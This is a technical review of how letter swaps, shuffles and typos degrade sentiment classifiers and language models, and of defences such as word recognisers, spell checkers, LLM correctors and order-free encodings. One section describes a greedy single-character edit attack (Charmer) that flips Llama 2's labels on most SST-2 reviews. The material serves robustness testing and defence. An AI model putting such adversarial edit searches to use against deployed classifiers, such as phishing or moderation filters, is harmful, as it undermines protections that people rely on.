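The accuracy losses on maths problems probably overstate the effect of misspelling alone, because swapping the digits of 21 gives 12, which changes the problem. The size of the losses also seems to depend on details of the set-up. In a control experiment in the same paper, with the same Llama model, task and rate of swaps, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points instead of 27.8.

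The most useful finding for sentiment is that swapping letters does more harm in the words needed for the answer. In maths problems with an irrelevant sentence added, accuracy fell by 21.0 points when letters were swapped in the part needed for the answer, and by 2.5 points when they were swapped in an equally long stretch of the irrelevant sentence. A short review with one telling adjective may behave more like a maths problem than like a passage used for a yes-or-no question, which often contains the answer in more than one form.

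The same typos harm some models far more than others. Ganesh and colleagues tested 41 open models, none with more than 9 billion parameters and the newest from early 2025, on 500 requests to a voice assistant. For each request, the model had to choose among 60 possible intentions. Of four changes to the input, typos did the most damage, and the 28 reasonably accurate models lost between 1.3 and 25.9 points. Swapping neighbouring words lowered scores by 2.2 points on average. Removing punctuation made almost no difference, and removing capitals had no effect on any model, presumably because the requests were already in lower case.

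Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost the least accuracy, and Ganesh and colleagues recommend it for text with many typos. But Qwen2-7B-Instruct started from a higher accuracy, so after losing 11.7 points it was still at 60.1%, effectively tied with the recommended model's 61.1% on 500 requests. The typos came from a single random seed and included no letter swaps, so the ranking could easily change for shuffled reviews.

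Larger models aren't reliably more robust. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with one typo per ten words, the smallest Gemma 3 model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%, but the smallest and largest Qwen3 models both lost 5.7%. *LANTERN* (2026), which tests older open models such as Llama-3.1 and Phi-4, finds no clear link between size and robustness to typos. *Brittlebench* reports that even the largest models it covers lose several points after changes such as typos and altered spacing. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, lost about as much as the open models.

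### A search for the worst edit

All of these tests added typos at random. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead ran a faster version of Charmer, their greedy search over single-character edits, on Llama 2-Chat 7B, a model from 2023. On SST-2, the attack changed the model's label for 95.47% of the reviews it had labelled correctly, using 2.55 edits on average. Against BERT, the same version succeeded on every review, using 1.74 edits on average. Llama 2 therefore required less than one extra edit on average, although it has more than sixty times as many parameters as BERT.

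The 95.47% comes from a sentiment task, unlike the tests on newer models, but the attack didn't shuffle letters. One or two adjacent swaps would change about as much text as Charmer did but give the attacker far fewer options. A first-letter shuffle of a long word has thousands of options and may need many more than two or three edits. The 95.47% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how well a search over shuffles would do.

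The attack also relied on label probabilities. An attacker who sees only a written answer can't tell whether a failed edit brought the model closer to a mistake, so a greedy search is harder to guide. Hiding the probabilities gives a language model some protection, but no more than it gives any other classifier.

It is still unclear how much newer models have improved against such a search. Random swaps reduce GPT-5.4's performance only slightly, but random tests don't measure the worst case.

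### What to fix before testing a prompted model

Testing a prompted model involves choices that don't arise with a trained classifier, and any of them can change the result as much as the shuffling does. *Brittlebench* finds that padding the prompt with extra text can reduce performance by up to 27%. The tester should therefore choose a prompt using clean reviews, record it and the exact model version, and use the same prompt for the shuffled reviews. The shuffle should alter only the review, not the instructions or label names.

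Solved examples in the prompt raise accuracy, but they may not make the model more robust. When Zhao and colleagues varied the number of examples from none to five, the gap between clean and misspelled text hardly changed. Scrambling the examples too doesn't reliably help. In Cao and colleagues' maths test with fully scrambled questions, scrambling the examples raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 29.9% to 35.0% but lowered GPT-4's from 64.2% to 60.2%.

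The labels "positive" and "negative" may give different results from "good" and "bad" because the model compares the probabilities of particular tokens. A label that the tokeniser splits into several pieces needs a rule for combining their probabilities. If the model writes its answer instead, the tester should count invalid answers separately from wrong labels. A rise in invalid answers on shuffled reviews calls for a clearer prompt or a longer answer limit, but may not require a defence against misspelling.

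Many chatbots pick each token partly at random, so the same review may get different labels on different runs. This is a serious problem for a search that tries many misspellings. If a model mislabels a clean review 2% of the time, fifty tries will produce at least one wrong label 64% of the time, even if the misspellings have no effect. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this randomness. Hosted models can still vary a little, so the tester should rerun each successful misspelling several times, along with the original review.

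More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more robust to letter changes. Across the four tasks in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, GPT-5.4 lost 5.0 points to swaps with reasoning off and 8.7 with reasoning on high. For replaced letters, it lost 9.3 and 14.7 points. Each task had only 100 questions, so the difference for swaps could easily be chance, and the difference for replaced letters is only suggestive. None of the tasks was sentiment classification, so testers should try both settings and give the reasoning enough tokens to finish.

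SST has been public since 2013, so a language model may have been trained on its sentences and labels. Cao and colleagues used recent news to avoid this problem, and a tester can do the same with recent reviews.

Finally, the tester has to decide whether to warn the model about misspellings. When Zhuo and colleagues told Qwen3-30B to remove the inserted characters, its accuracy on maths with reasoning on rose from 57.5% to 72.8%. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, a prompt that warned Llama-3.1-8B about noise made results worse in all four conditions. With swapped letters, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 73% to about 65%. The two studies used different models, instructions and kinds of damage to the text. Asking a model to write out a clean copy first may work better than telling it to expect errors, but this uses the model as a spelling corrector. The tester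 should also run any such prompt on clean reviews, since a model warned about misspellings may change correct words.

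## Correcting the spelling before classification

A shuffled word does harm mostly because the classifier doesn't receive the word the writer meant, so an obvious defence is to restore that word first. A *word recogniser* W predicts the intended words from the misspelled review, and an ordinary classifier C then labels the result. The label of a review s is therefore C(W(s)).

Pruthi and colleagues train the recogniser separately from the classifier, so the classifier stays as it is and one recogniser can serve several classifiers. The recogniser needs no labelled reviews, because it can learn by restoring any clean text that a program has misspelled. When an attacker chose one letter swap per review, retraining BERT on misspelled reviews raised its accuracy from 64.1% to at most 69.2%, while the best recogniser raised it to 89.1%.

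### Two letters and a count

The recogniser is a version of the semi-character network, which Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues introduced in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* (2016). It turns each word into three lists of numbers, each with one place for every character in use:

x = [first; inner; last].

The first list is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position for the word's first letter and 0 everywhere else. The last list does the same for the final letter. The inner list counts how often each letter occurs between those two. For "beautiful", the first list has a 1 for *b*, the last has a 1 for *l*, and the inner list has a 2 for *u* and a 1 each for *a*, *e*, *f*, *i* and *t*. Sakaguchi and colleagues used 76 characters, so every word becomes 3 × 76 = 228 numbers.

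An LSTM reads these lists in order and carries information forward from earlier words. At each position it gives a probability to every word in a fixed vocabulary (10,000 words here) and outputs the most probable one. Training raises the probability of the correct spelling. Pruthi and colleagues run the LSTM in both directions, so each prediction can also use later words.

Sakaguchi and colleagues shuffled the inner letters of every word of four or more letters in a standard set of test sentences. Their network restored 98.96% of the words, whereas the spell checker Enchant restored 57.15%. As Pruthi and colleagues point out, these figures cover only words in the network's vocabulary, which favours the network. Accuracy was still 98.69% when training took no account of earlier words, since few words have the same first, last and inner letters as another word. A version with a 2 MB model file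 reached 98.48%, so the network should add little delay.

### Why an inner shuffle changes nothing

The input doesn't record the order of the inner letters, so "beuatiful" and "bfuitaeul" produce the same 228 numbers as "beautiful". The recogniser must therefore output the same word for all three, whether or not that word is right.

This explains a striking result. When Pruthi and colleagues put a recogniser in front of BERT and replaced every word it didn't know with "a", accuracy was 88.3% on clean reviews, 88.3% after the most harmful swap and 88.3% after two. The swaps had no effect because the text reaching BERT was identical each time. The same argument covers every inner shuffle of any number of words, so 88.3% is this system's worst-case accuracy for all of them, and no search is needed to establish it. (With two of the other classifiers, a second swap lowers the reported accuracy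 by 0.1 or 0.2 points. The encoding can't account for that, so the cause is presumably some detail of the program.)

### What happens when the last letter moves

A first-letter shuffle can change the input, but only slightly.

| Part of the input | "beautiful" | "bfuitaeul" (inner shuffle) | "blufituae" (first-letter shuffle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | b | b | b |
| Inner letters | a, e, f, i, t, u, u | a, e, f, i, t, u, u | a, f, i, l, t, u, u |
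| Last letter | l | l | e |

For "blufituae", four of the 228 numbers change. In the last list, *l* goes from 1 to 0 and *e* from 0 to 1. In the inner list, *e* goes from 1 to 0 and *l* from 0 to 1.

A shuffle changes this network's input only if it changes the word's last letter. "Beautiful" has seven different movable letters, so the 20,159 shuffles that keep its first letter in place produce only seven inputs, six of them different from the input for the correct spelling. The nine-word review about a triumph has 43,557 versions with one shuffled word, but they give the network only 28 new inputs. Even if the attacker may shuffle every word at once, there are only 35,280 inputs, including the original. At a thousand short texts a second, a tester could run them all in 35 seconds and know the exact worst case for that review. This works only if the system never passes the raw misspelling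 to the classifier.

A recogniser with few possible inputs can still get them wrong. Both groups trained these networks on words whose last letter stayed in place, and neither tested them on words whose last letter had moved, so the 98.96% does not measure how well they handle words like "blufituae".

The remedy is to drop the separate list for the last letter. Sakaguchi and colleagues trained such a variant, with one list for the first letter and one that counts all the others:

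x = [first; inner + last].

In this variant, every first-letter shuffle of a word gives the same input as the correct spelling, as inner shuffles did in the original network. The variant restored 98.68% of words, only 0.28 percentage points less than the original. The test covered spelling correction but not classification of the corrected text.

However, the variant confuses more anagrams than the original network. The original already confused pairs such as "form" and "from" or "trial" and "trail", and the variant also confused "quiet" with "quite" and "lost" with "lots". It turned "heat" into "hate", which could reverse the predicted sentiment of a review. Since a correctly spelled "heat" gives the same input as a shuffled one, the variant would make that mistake on clean text as well. It has only the surrounding words to distinguish such pairs. The fixed encodings in the next section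 ignore letter order in a similar way but don't try to predict the word.

### Words outside the vocabulary

A recogniser can only output words from its vocabulary. Pruthi and colleagues limited theirs to 10,000 words, and 5.25% of the words in their test reviews never occurred in the training reviews. For an unfamiliar word, the network usually outputs UNK, and the system then needs a fallback. They compared three:

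- *Pass-through* hands the word to the classifier as written, including any misspelling.
- *Neutral word* replaces it with "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- *Background model* passes it to a second recogniser, trained on 54,000 longer film reviews with a vocabulary of 78,470 words.

The word error rate is the percentage of words the corrector got wrong when every word of four or more letters, except stopwords, was misspelled. The accuracies below are for BERT against the most harmful edit the search found.

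| Fallback | Word errors, swaps | Word errors, mixed edits | Sensitivity, mixed edits | Clean accuracy | One swap | One edit of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no recogniser | – | – | – | 90.3% | 64.1% | 45.8% |
| pass-through | 8.5% | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 85.5% | 68.0% |
| neutral word | 8.7% | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% |
| background model | 5.4% | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 89.1% | 73.0% |

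The background model had an error rate of 8.7% on mixed edits when it was used for every word, compared with 6.9% when it was used only as a fallback. A small vocabulary drawn from the right kind of text is better for common words, and the background model's large vocabulary is best kept for the rest.

Judged by word errors, the neutral word is the worst of the three, yet it gives the best protection against edits of any kind. The explanation lies in *sensitivity*, the share of misspellings that give the classifier different inputs:

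sensitivity = average over reviews s of [number of different values among V(W(s₁)), …, V(W(sₙ))] / n.

Here s₁ to sₙ are the versions of a review in which one randomly chosen word is replaced by each of its n possible misspellings in turn. V converts the recogniser's output into the classifier's input, such as a sequence of tokens. Suppose a word has 100 misspellings. A recogniser that turns all of them into the same wrong word has a sensitivity of 1% and gives the attacker one chance to change the label. A recogniser that restores 90 of them and turns the other ten into ten different words makes far fewer errors but gives the attacker ten chances.

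Sensitivities can be compared only for the same kind of edit, because the lowest possible value depends on the number of possible edits. "Beautiful" has six adjacent swaps, so its sensitivity to swaps is 1/6, or 17%, even if all six give the same output. An attacker can add a letter in about 200 ways, so if all of those gave the same output, the sensitivity would be 0.5%.

The effect of each fallback also depends on the classifier. A word-level model turns every unknown string into UNK, so its sensitivity to mixed edits is 11.3% with either pass-through or the neutral word. With the background model, its sensitivity is 13.1%, because the background model turns some misspellings into real but wrong words. Against one edit of any kind, the word-level model scored 63.2% with either of the simpler fallbacks and 59.6% with the background model, even though the background model made about a third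 fewer word errors.

These gaps are small for the size of the test. The defended BERT figures for mixed edits are all multiples of half a point, which is consistent with a test of 200 reviews. If so, the margin of error is about ±6 points. But the neutral word did better than the background model on all four classifiers, with one edit and with two, so the ranking is probably real.

The order reverses when attackers can only swap letters. With BERT, the background model scores 89.1% and the neutral word 88.3%, because an attacker who can't change the recogniser's input gains nothing from its larger vocabulary. The background model's loss of 0.2 points from its clean score may come from words outside both vocabularies. If shuffling is the only threat and the encoding covers every letter that may move, the more accurate recogniser is the better choice. Sensitivity becomes important once attackers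 can add or replace letters.

### Ordinary spell checkers

A developer may prefer an existing spell checker to a trained recogniser. Pruthi and colleagues tested After the Deadline, an open-source, context-aware checker that they had found to be the best of the free ones.

| Classifier and edit | No defence | After the Deadline | Recogniser with neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, one swap | 64.3% | 76.2% | 80.1% |
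| Word-level, one added letter | 60.0% | 55.6% | 67.2% |
| BERT, one swap | 64.1% | 84.5% | 88.3% |
| BERT, one added letter | 46.2% | 77.0% | 78.0% |

The checker helps a good deal against swaps. When the attacker adds a letter, it almost matches the recogniser on BERT, but the word-level model does worse with the checker than with no defence. Without the checker, most words with an added letter become UNK. The checker replaces some of them with wrong real words, and the attacker can look for one that carries the opposite sentiment.

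Heavier shuffles are harder to correct, because most checkers look for dictionary words within a few edits of the misspelling. "Blufituae" is at least five letter edits from "beautiful", so a checker with a limit of two will never suggest the right word. In tests by Sakaguchi and colleagues, two commercial checkers restored only about 54% of words with shuffled inner letters, roughly the same as Enchant. When they ran the famous Cambridge paragraph through these programs, Enchant changed the shuffled form of "important" to "omnipresent", and one of the commercial checkers changed it to "impotent".

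Spelling checkers still have trouble with misspellings more than one edit from the intended word. *LipSpell* (2026) presents a checker that also uses pronunciation and keyboard layout. On 1,000 real misspellings from the TOEFL-Spell collection, its first suggestion was right for 77.3%, compared with 72.8% for the widely used Aspell. It was right for 86.6% of the 788 misspellings at most one edit from the intended word, but for only 42.9% of the other 212. Such a program can correct an adjacent swap, but not most first-letter shuffles of a long word.

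### What correction costs

A corrector will also change some reviews that contain no misspellings, and names are affected most. Pruthi and colleagues repeated their experiment on paraphrase detection, in which BERT decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the neutral word, accuracy on 200 clean pairs fell from 89.0% to 84.0%, because the system replaced correctly spelled names with "a", which made sentences about different people look more alike. Pass-through leaves unfamiliar names intact, so clean accuracy stayed at 89.0%, and accuracy under a one-edit attack was still 84.5%.

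Film reviews depend less on names, so accuracy fell less, from 90.3% to 88.3%. The most harmful single swap lowers BERT's accuracy by 26.2 points without a recogniser and by none with the neutral word. The recogniser therefore raises overall accuracy only if an attacker alters more than 2.0/26.2, or about 8%, of reviews. For the background model, which lowers accuracy on clean text by one point, the figure is about 4%.

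The arithmetic is less favourable for accidental typos, because correct words far outnumber misspelled ones. Suppose that 100 words in 10,000 contain typos, and that a corrector repairs 90% of those but wrongly changes 1% of the correct words. It repairs 90 words and spoils 99. For this reason, researchers often score correctors with F0.5, which gives more weight to precision (P, the share of changes that are right) than to recall (R, the share of errors repaired):

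F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R).

Gunathilake, Karunarathna and colleagues (2025), in *LMSpell*, use F0.5 because they consider missing a misspelling better than making a wrong correction. That preference suits proofreading, but in an attack the missed misspelling may be the one the attacker chose, so F0.5 shouldn't be the deciding measure when choosing a corrector as a defence.

Slang and unusual spellings can carry meaning. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* notes that writers lengthen words such as "goooood" for emphasis, which makes the spelling a sign of sentiment. A corrector that outputs "good" loses the emphasis. That may not matter when the only labels are positive and negative, but it could when a classifier has to separate "positive" from "very positive". The survey also warns that correction can remove traces of dialect, and notes that "labor" and "labour" are both standard,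 so there isn't always one right spelling to restore.

Correction can also hurt on specialised or newer text. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) ran emails through the checker Autocorrect and a program that separates run-together words, then retrained 15 phishing detectors on the corrected text. They had rejected another checker, pyspellchecker, because it made unnecessary edits. On emails from a later period, F1, which balances missed phishing against false alarms, rose for nine detectors and fell for six, although they conclude that the extra steps consistently helped. The best detector without correction scored 86.64% and the best with it 84.39%. Correction helped that detector catch slightly more phishing but also made it raise more false alarms. One possible cause is that newer emails contain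 names and terms missing from the checker's dictionary, though they didn't test this.

The benefit of correction depends on how much the errors lowered performance. In *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (2025), correction restored a genre classifier's accuracy to its level on clean text, but the errors had lowered it only slightly. The gain can be much larger when a task depends on single words, as the sentiment of a short review often does. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) cites a study of pathology records in which correction raised the F1 score for finding medical terms from 0.60 to 0.85.

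### Language models as correctors

Large language models can restore words that are far from their correct spelling, and GPT-4 already recovered first-letter shuffles well in 2023. However, these models can also change words that were spelled correctly.

In *ExplainableGuard*, Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used the reasoning model DeepSeek-Reasoner to clean each text before GPT-3.5 classified it. They prompted the model to check letters, words, sentence structure and meaning in turn, then output a cleaned text and an explanation. On SST-2, the attack success rate fell from 56.0% to 40.9%, and from 75.2% to 48.6% with a stronger version of the attack. On longer IMDB reviews, it fell from 38.7% to 30.1%. The attacks mixed misspellings with changed and added words, so correcting them was harder than undoing shuffles.

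In one of their successful examples, a mostly warm IMDB review ended with "I hate the movie", and the model changed "hate" to "love" because the word didn't fit the rest. The correction was right, because the attack had altered the word. But honest reviewers also sometimes praise the acting and hate the film. A corrector that makes the same change in such a review determines the sentiment before the text reaches the classifier. The reported success rates are all for attacked texts, so they don't measure how often this happens to ordinary reviews.

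Guan and colleagues also say that the model is too slow for real-time use with many texts, because it writes out its reasoning for each one.

A narrower instruction gives better results. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) told current models to modernise the spelling of 7,489 words and punctuation marks from English texts of 1500 to 1650, such as "fallynge" for "falling", without adding, removing or replacing words. Most models were right more than 97% of the time, and the best, GLM-5.2, reached 97.98%. Leaving every word unchanged would have scored 74%, but an error rate of about 2% on text with unfamiliar old spellings is still low. One model scored only 32% because it often returned labels such as "no_change" instead of the word, and a program that passed such output to a classifier would fail even without an attack.

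The tests by Tichý and colleagues also show that word-by-word prompting can use many tokens, because each request repeats the instructions and the context. Across their nine tasks, the models used an average of about 10,000 tokens per item. Correcting a whole review in one request uses far fewer tokens, but gives the model more opportunity to rewrite it.

A simple program can limit the rewriting. For a task in Old English, Tichý and colleagues checked each answer against a dictionary and, if it wasn't there, usually asked the model to choose again from similar entries. The check repaired 2,715 wrong answers and spoiled 220 right ones. Shuffled letters allow a stricter check. A correct restoration has exactly the same letters as the misspelling, so the program can reject any change that adds, drops or replaces a letter. This would stop the model from changing "hate" to "love" but let it change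 "blufituae" to "beautiful". It would also block the right correction of an ordinary typo such as "beautful", so it suits only systems where shuffling is the main threat.

Using a second model to review the corrections is less promising. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) gave GPT models sentences with suggested grammar corrections marked and asked them for a final version, but the overall score fell.

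Smaller models may be enough to correct the spelling. Gunathilake and colleagues trained several language models on about 5,000 sentences in each of nine languages, not including English. The smallest, with 270 million parameters, beat Aspell in every language where they could compare the two. In French, its F0.5 was 69.1, compared with 36.7 for Aspell and 87.2 for a model with 9 billion parameters. They also found that artificial misspellings were good enough as training data, so a developer could make a training set by shuffling letters in clean reviews.

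Some correctors ignore the misspelling itself. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes a defence that hides words and uses a masked language model, such as BERT, to fill the gaps from context. This defence improved accuracy under several attacks on SST-2 and other standard datasets. But in "a ___ film", "great" and "dreadful" both fit, so the method is risky if the hidden word is the only one that expresses the opinion.

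Correcting the spelling should help less when the classifier is a large language model. Tao and colleagues conclude that correction helps sentence-embedding models most, because damaged letters disturb their output more. A large language model may also correct the text without being asked. Qwen3-30B did this with almost every misspelled or shuffled maths problem that Zhuo and colleagues gave it, except at the two highest typo rates, where it couldn't work out the words.

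None of these studies searches for the worst shuffle against a classifier that uses a language model to correct its input, so the worst-case accuracy of this defense is unknown. The corrector's sensitivity could be high, since a language model can output any text. It may also correct the same misspelling differently on different runs, even at temperature zero. When Tichý and colleagues had models sort uses of the word "like" at that temperature, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave identical answers on repeated runs, but DeepSeek-V4 Pro didn't.

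### Choosing a corrector and noticing when it fails

The first decision is which letters the encoding may ignore, because this determines which shuffles can't have any effect. The next decisions are which fallback and vocabulary to use, and whether to correct every word or only those missing from a dictionary. Each choice has its own typical failure, and most of these failures are visible in the corrector's output before they show up in the classifier's accuracy.

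| Choice | When it makes sense | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate list for the last letter | attackers keep both end letters in place | outputs differ between shuffles of the same word |
| Last letter counted with the rest | the last letter may move | clean reviews come back with anagrams, such as "hate" for "heat" |
| Pass-through | names matter, or the classifier is word-level | most successful attacks use rare words |
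| Neutral word | attackers may also add or replace letters | many words in clean reviews become "a" |
| Background model | shuffling is the main threat | misspellings turn into real words with a different sentiment |
| Ordinary spell checker | light, accidental typos | long shuffled words come back unchanged or as unrelated words |
| Language model | heavy shuffles, few texts, no hurry | sentences come back reworded, or the same input gives different outputs |
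| Correcting only words missing from a dictionary | the text contains few misspellings | "sacred" for "scared" passes unnoticed |

A quick way to check the corrector is to run it on a thousand clean reviews and read every word it changes. Nearly all the changes will be mistakes, and they show which names, slang and technical terms the vocabulary lacks. The tester can then classify the reviews before and after correction and look at those whose label changed. If the same few miscorrected words appear in most of them, adding those words to the vocabulary may be enough. If the miscorrected words vary from review to review, the recogniser probably needs training on text closer to these reviews.

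## Encodings that ignore the order of letters

A word recogniser guesses which word the writer meant, and some of its guesses are wrong. If shuffling is the only threat, a developer can avoid guessing by putting the letters of every word into a standard order before the classifier reads them. The simplest rule for first-letter shuffles keeps the first letter in place and sorts the rest alphabetically. "Beautiful" becomes "baefiltuu", and so do "beuatiful", "blufituae" and the 20,157 other misspellings that the shuffle allows. The sorted form is an *order-free encoding*, a representation of a word that stays the same when the movable letters change places. The developer trains the classifier on reviews encoded this way and encodes each new review before classifying it.

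Let E be the encoding, C the classifier, s a review and s′ the same review after any number of first-letter shuffles. Two lines prove that both versions get the same label:

1. Each shuffled word keeps its first letter and the same collection of later letters, and E uses nothing else, so E(s′) = E(s).
2. Therefore C(E(s′)) = C(E(s)).

The proof holds for any classifier, even if the attacker knows everything about it. Worst-case accuracy under first-letter shuffles therefore equals the system's accuracy on clean reviews. Negations are safe too, because the encoding turns both "nto" and "not" into "not".

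The proof assumes that word boundaries do not change. If the program splits "isn't" at the apostrophe and the attacker may move the apostrophe, the original and shuffled versions produce different pieces, so the encoding must use the same definition of a word as the shuffle rule. The proof also assumes that the attacker makes no other edits. One extra *l* turns "baefiltuu" into "baefilltuu", which the classifier has probably never seen. As *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* points out, methods of this kind counter one specific type of misspelling. Finally, the proof assumes that the classifier receives only the encoded text and always gives the same input the same label.

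Finally, the classifier must be trained on text encoded the same way as the text it will classify. If it were trained on ordinary spelling, shuffling would still never change its labels, but they would often be wrong because the classifier can get little information from encoded words such as "baefiltuu". A developer can check the program by encoding a few thousand reviews along with shuffled copies. Any difference between the encodings of a review and its copy means there is a bug.

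### Earlier encodings

Earlier encodings discarded letter order without sorting. The semi-character network counts a word's inner letters. Belinkov and Bisk used an even simpler encoding for machine translation, representing each word by the average of its letters' vectors, which stays the same even if the first letter moves. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. On French, a network that processed the letters in order scored 42.5 on clean text and 1.7 when every word was completely shuffled. The averaging network scored 34.3 on both.

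That is a large gain on shuffled text, but the score on clean text fell by eight points. On Czech, the averaging network scored only 3.7, compared with 26.0 for the ordinary network on clean text. Belinkov and Bisk suggest that the complex word forms of Czech may be the reason. Averaging also discards a word's length, so "to" and "toot" have the same average because each is half *t* and half *o*. Sorting keeps every letter, and the model can learn a separate embedding for each sorted word instead of deriving its meaning from an average of its letters.

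The averaging network also did worse than the ordinary one on French text with one keyboard typo per word, scoring 4.3 against 8.3. Ignoring letter order can therefore make a model more vulnerable to other edits.

Malykh, Logacheva and Khakhulin (2018), in *Robust Word Vectors*, kept some of the letter order. Their encoding, RoVe, combines a count of each letter in a word with the word's first three and last three letters in their original order. A network adjusts the result according to the surrounding words. They describe RoVe as invariant to swapped letters, but note that this holds only for swaps that don't involve the first three or last three letters. Of the 20,159 shuffles of "beautiful" that keep the first letter in place, only five leave RoVe's input unchanged. Words with fewer than eight letters have no such shuffles.

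In one experiment, removing the record of letter order at the ends of words and keeping only the letter counts made RoVe worse at recognising paraphrases in English, with or without typos. That order evidently carries useful information, so an encoding should ignore only the order of letters that the attacker can rearrange.

### Words that become identical

The cost of sorting is that some different words end up with the same spelling. How many depends on which letters the encoding sorts.

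| Words | Inner letters sorted | All but the first sorted | All letters sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| form, from | both "form" | both "fmor" | both "fmor" |
| best, bets | "best" and "bets" | both "best" | both "best" |
| silent, listen | "seilnt" and "leistn" | "seilnt" and "leinst" | both "eilnst" |

If an encoding keeps the first letter in place and ignores the order of the rest, "form" and "from" get the same code, and so do "best" and "bets". If it also keeps the last letter in place, "best" and "bets" get different codes, but "form" and "from" still share one. "Silent" and "listen" get different codes in both cases because their first letters differ.

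Sperduti and Moreo counted how many words merge in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of British writing and speech. Splitting it at spaces gave 1,094,782 different word forms. Sorting the inner letters merges 1,372 of these forms (0.13%) with at least one other, and sorting all the letters merges 13,904 (1.27%).

They didn't count merging words for the first-letter rule, but the number must lie between those two. If two words merge when only the inner letters are sorted, they have the same first letter, last letter and inner letters. Ignoring order, the letters after the first are therefore the same, so the words also merge under the first-letter rule. Any two words that merge under the first-letter rule contain exactly the same letters, so they also merge when all the letters are sorted.

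These percentages understate how often merging occurs in the corpus, because most of the million forms are rare and some of the merging words are very common. Multiplying the number of merging forms by their average frequency gives about 2.5 million occurrences with inner sorting (2.5% of the corpus) and about 36 million with full sorting (more than a third). The second figure exaggerates the problem, however. For example, full sorting merges "with" and "whit", but "whit" is so rare that a model can treat the merged form as "with" and almost always be right.

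Context also helps to identify the right word. Sperduti and Moreo hid each occurrence of a merging word in its sentence and compared the scores that an ordinary BERT gave to the words that could have stood there. The right word scored highest in 96.58% of cases for inner sorting and 97.01% for full sorting. Always choosing the more common word would also do fairly well, though they don't report how well. But when the right word was "cloud", BERT preferred it to the much more common "could" 99.9% of the time, so it was clearly using the context.

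BERT did much worse on some rarer pairs. It chose "spectre" over "sceptre" in only 39.1% of the sentences where "spectre" was right, and "enquire" over the name "Enrique" in 47.5%. The test was slightly easier than a classifier's task, because the words around the gap kept their normal spelling, while in a sorted review some of those words are ambiguous too.

Together, these results suggest that with inner sorting, BERT would misread roughly one word in 1,100, so fewer than one in fifty reviews of twenty words would contain a misread word. With full sorting, it would misread roughly one word in 90, and about a fifth of such reviews would contain a misread word. The error rate for the first-letter rule falls between these two, since giving BERT more words to choose from can only add errors. Most of the misread words would have little to do with sentiment.

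A sentiment classifier only needs to learn which sentiment a merged form usually indicates, not which word the writer used. "Great" and "grate" merge under the first-letter rule, but almost every occurrence in film reviews will be "great", so the merged form will still count as praise. Merging causes problems when both words are fairly common and suggest different verdicts. "Tired" and "tried" merge under either rule, but only "tired" is a criticism. "Stale" merges with "slate" under either rule, and also with "steal" under the first-letter rule.

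A developer can find these pairs by encoding the vocabulary of the training reviews and listing the words that have the same encoding. The developer can then count how often each word in a group appears in positive and negative reviews. If only a few pairs are harmful, they will probably have little effect on accuracy.

### Training on sorted text

An ordinary BERT tokeniser would cut a sorted word such as "baefiltuu" (from "beautiful") into arbitrary pieces, because it doesn't look like English. One solution is to train the whole model on sorted text from the start.

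In 2021, Sperduti, Moreo and Sebastiani tried this in *Garbled-Word Embeddings for Jumbled Text* with word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from the words around it. They sorted the inner letters of every word in the British National Corpus alphabetically, noting that any other fixed order would work as well. They then ran 17 tests of how well the vectors captured meaning, averaging over ten training runs. On one test, which compares the model's ratings of how related two words are with people's ratings, the correlation was 0.725 for vectors from ordinary text and 0.719 for vectors from inner-sorted text. Most of the other tests showed similarly small differences.

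Vectors from fully sorted text did far worse, with a correlation of 0.211 on the same test. Sperduti and colleagues conclude that the first and last letters need to stay in place. Later results with BERT suggest that this isn't true of classifiers in general, so the first-letter rule, which lets the last letter move, may still work.

For those, Sperduti and Moreo trained three small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia, one for each of their three tokenisers (ordinary text, inner letters sorted and all letters sorted). After 500,000 training steps, or about 20 hours, they trained the models further on each GLUE task. They also continued the general training of the two sorted models for up to two million steps. The scores on SST-2 were as follows:

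| Training steps | Ordinary text | Inner letters sorted | All letters sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.847 | 0.785 | 0.858 |
| 1,000,000 | – | 0.814 | 0.839 |
| 1,500,000 | – | 0.846 | 0.842 |
| 2,000,000 | – | 0.842 | 0.844 |

At 500,000 steps, the fully sorted model beat the inner-sorted one by more than seven points. Loss of information can't explain this, because anyone with the inner-sorted text could produce the fully sorted text from it. The inner-sorted model had probably learned less by then, or had an unlucky run, since each score comes from a single run. If the test used SST-2's public validation set of 872 sentences, as is usual, the choice of sentences alone adds a margin of error of about ±2.4 points to each score.

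After two million steps, both sorted models were within half a point of the ordinary one. But the ordinary model had only a quarter as much training, and Sperduti and Moreo didn't test whether more would have improved it. The results show that a model can learn sentiment from sorted text almost as well as a small ordinary BERT does, but they don't rule out that sorting lowers the score by several points with equal training. All of these models score well below the 90% or more that a full-sized BERT reaches on SST-2.

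Performance fell more on a task that involves judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the ordinary model scored a poor 0.195 and the fully sorted one never got above 0.083. With longer training, the inner-sorted model's average score over all eight GLUE tasks rose from 0.675 to 0.709, against 0.712 for the ordinary model, while the fully sorted model's average stayed at about 0.694. Sperduti and Moreo take this to mean that full sorting loses information, whereas inner sorting mainly slows learning.

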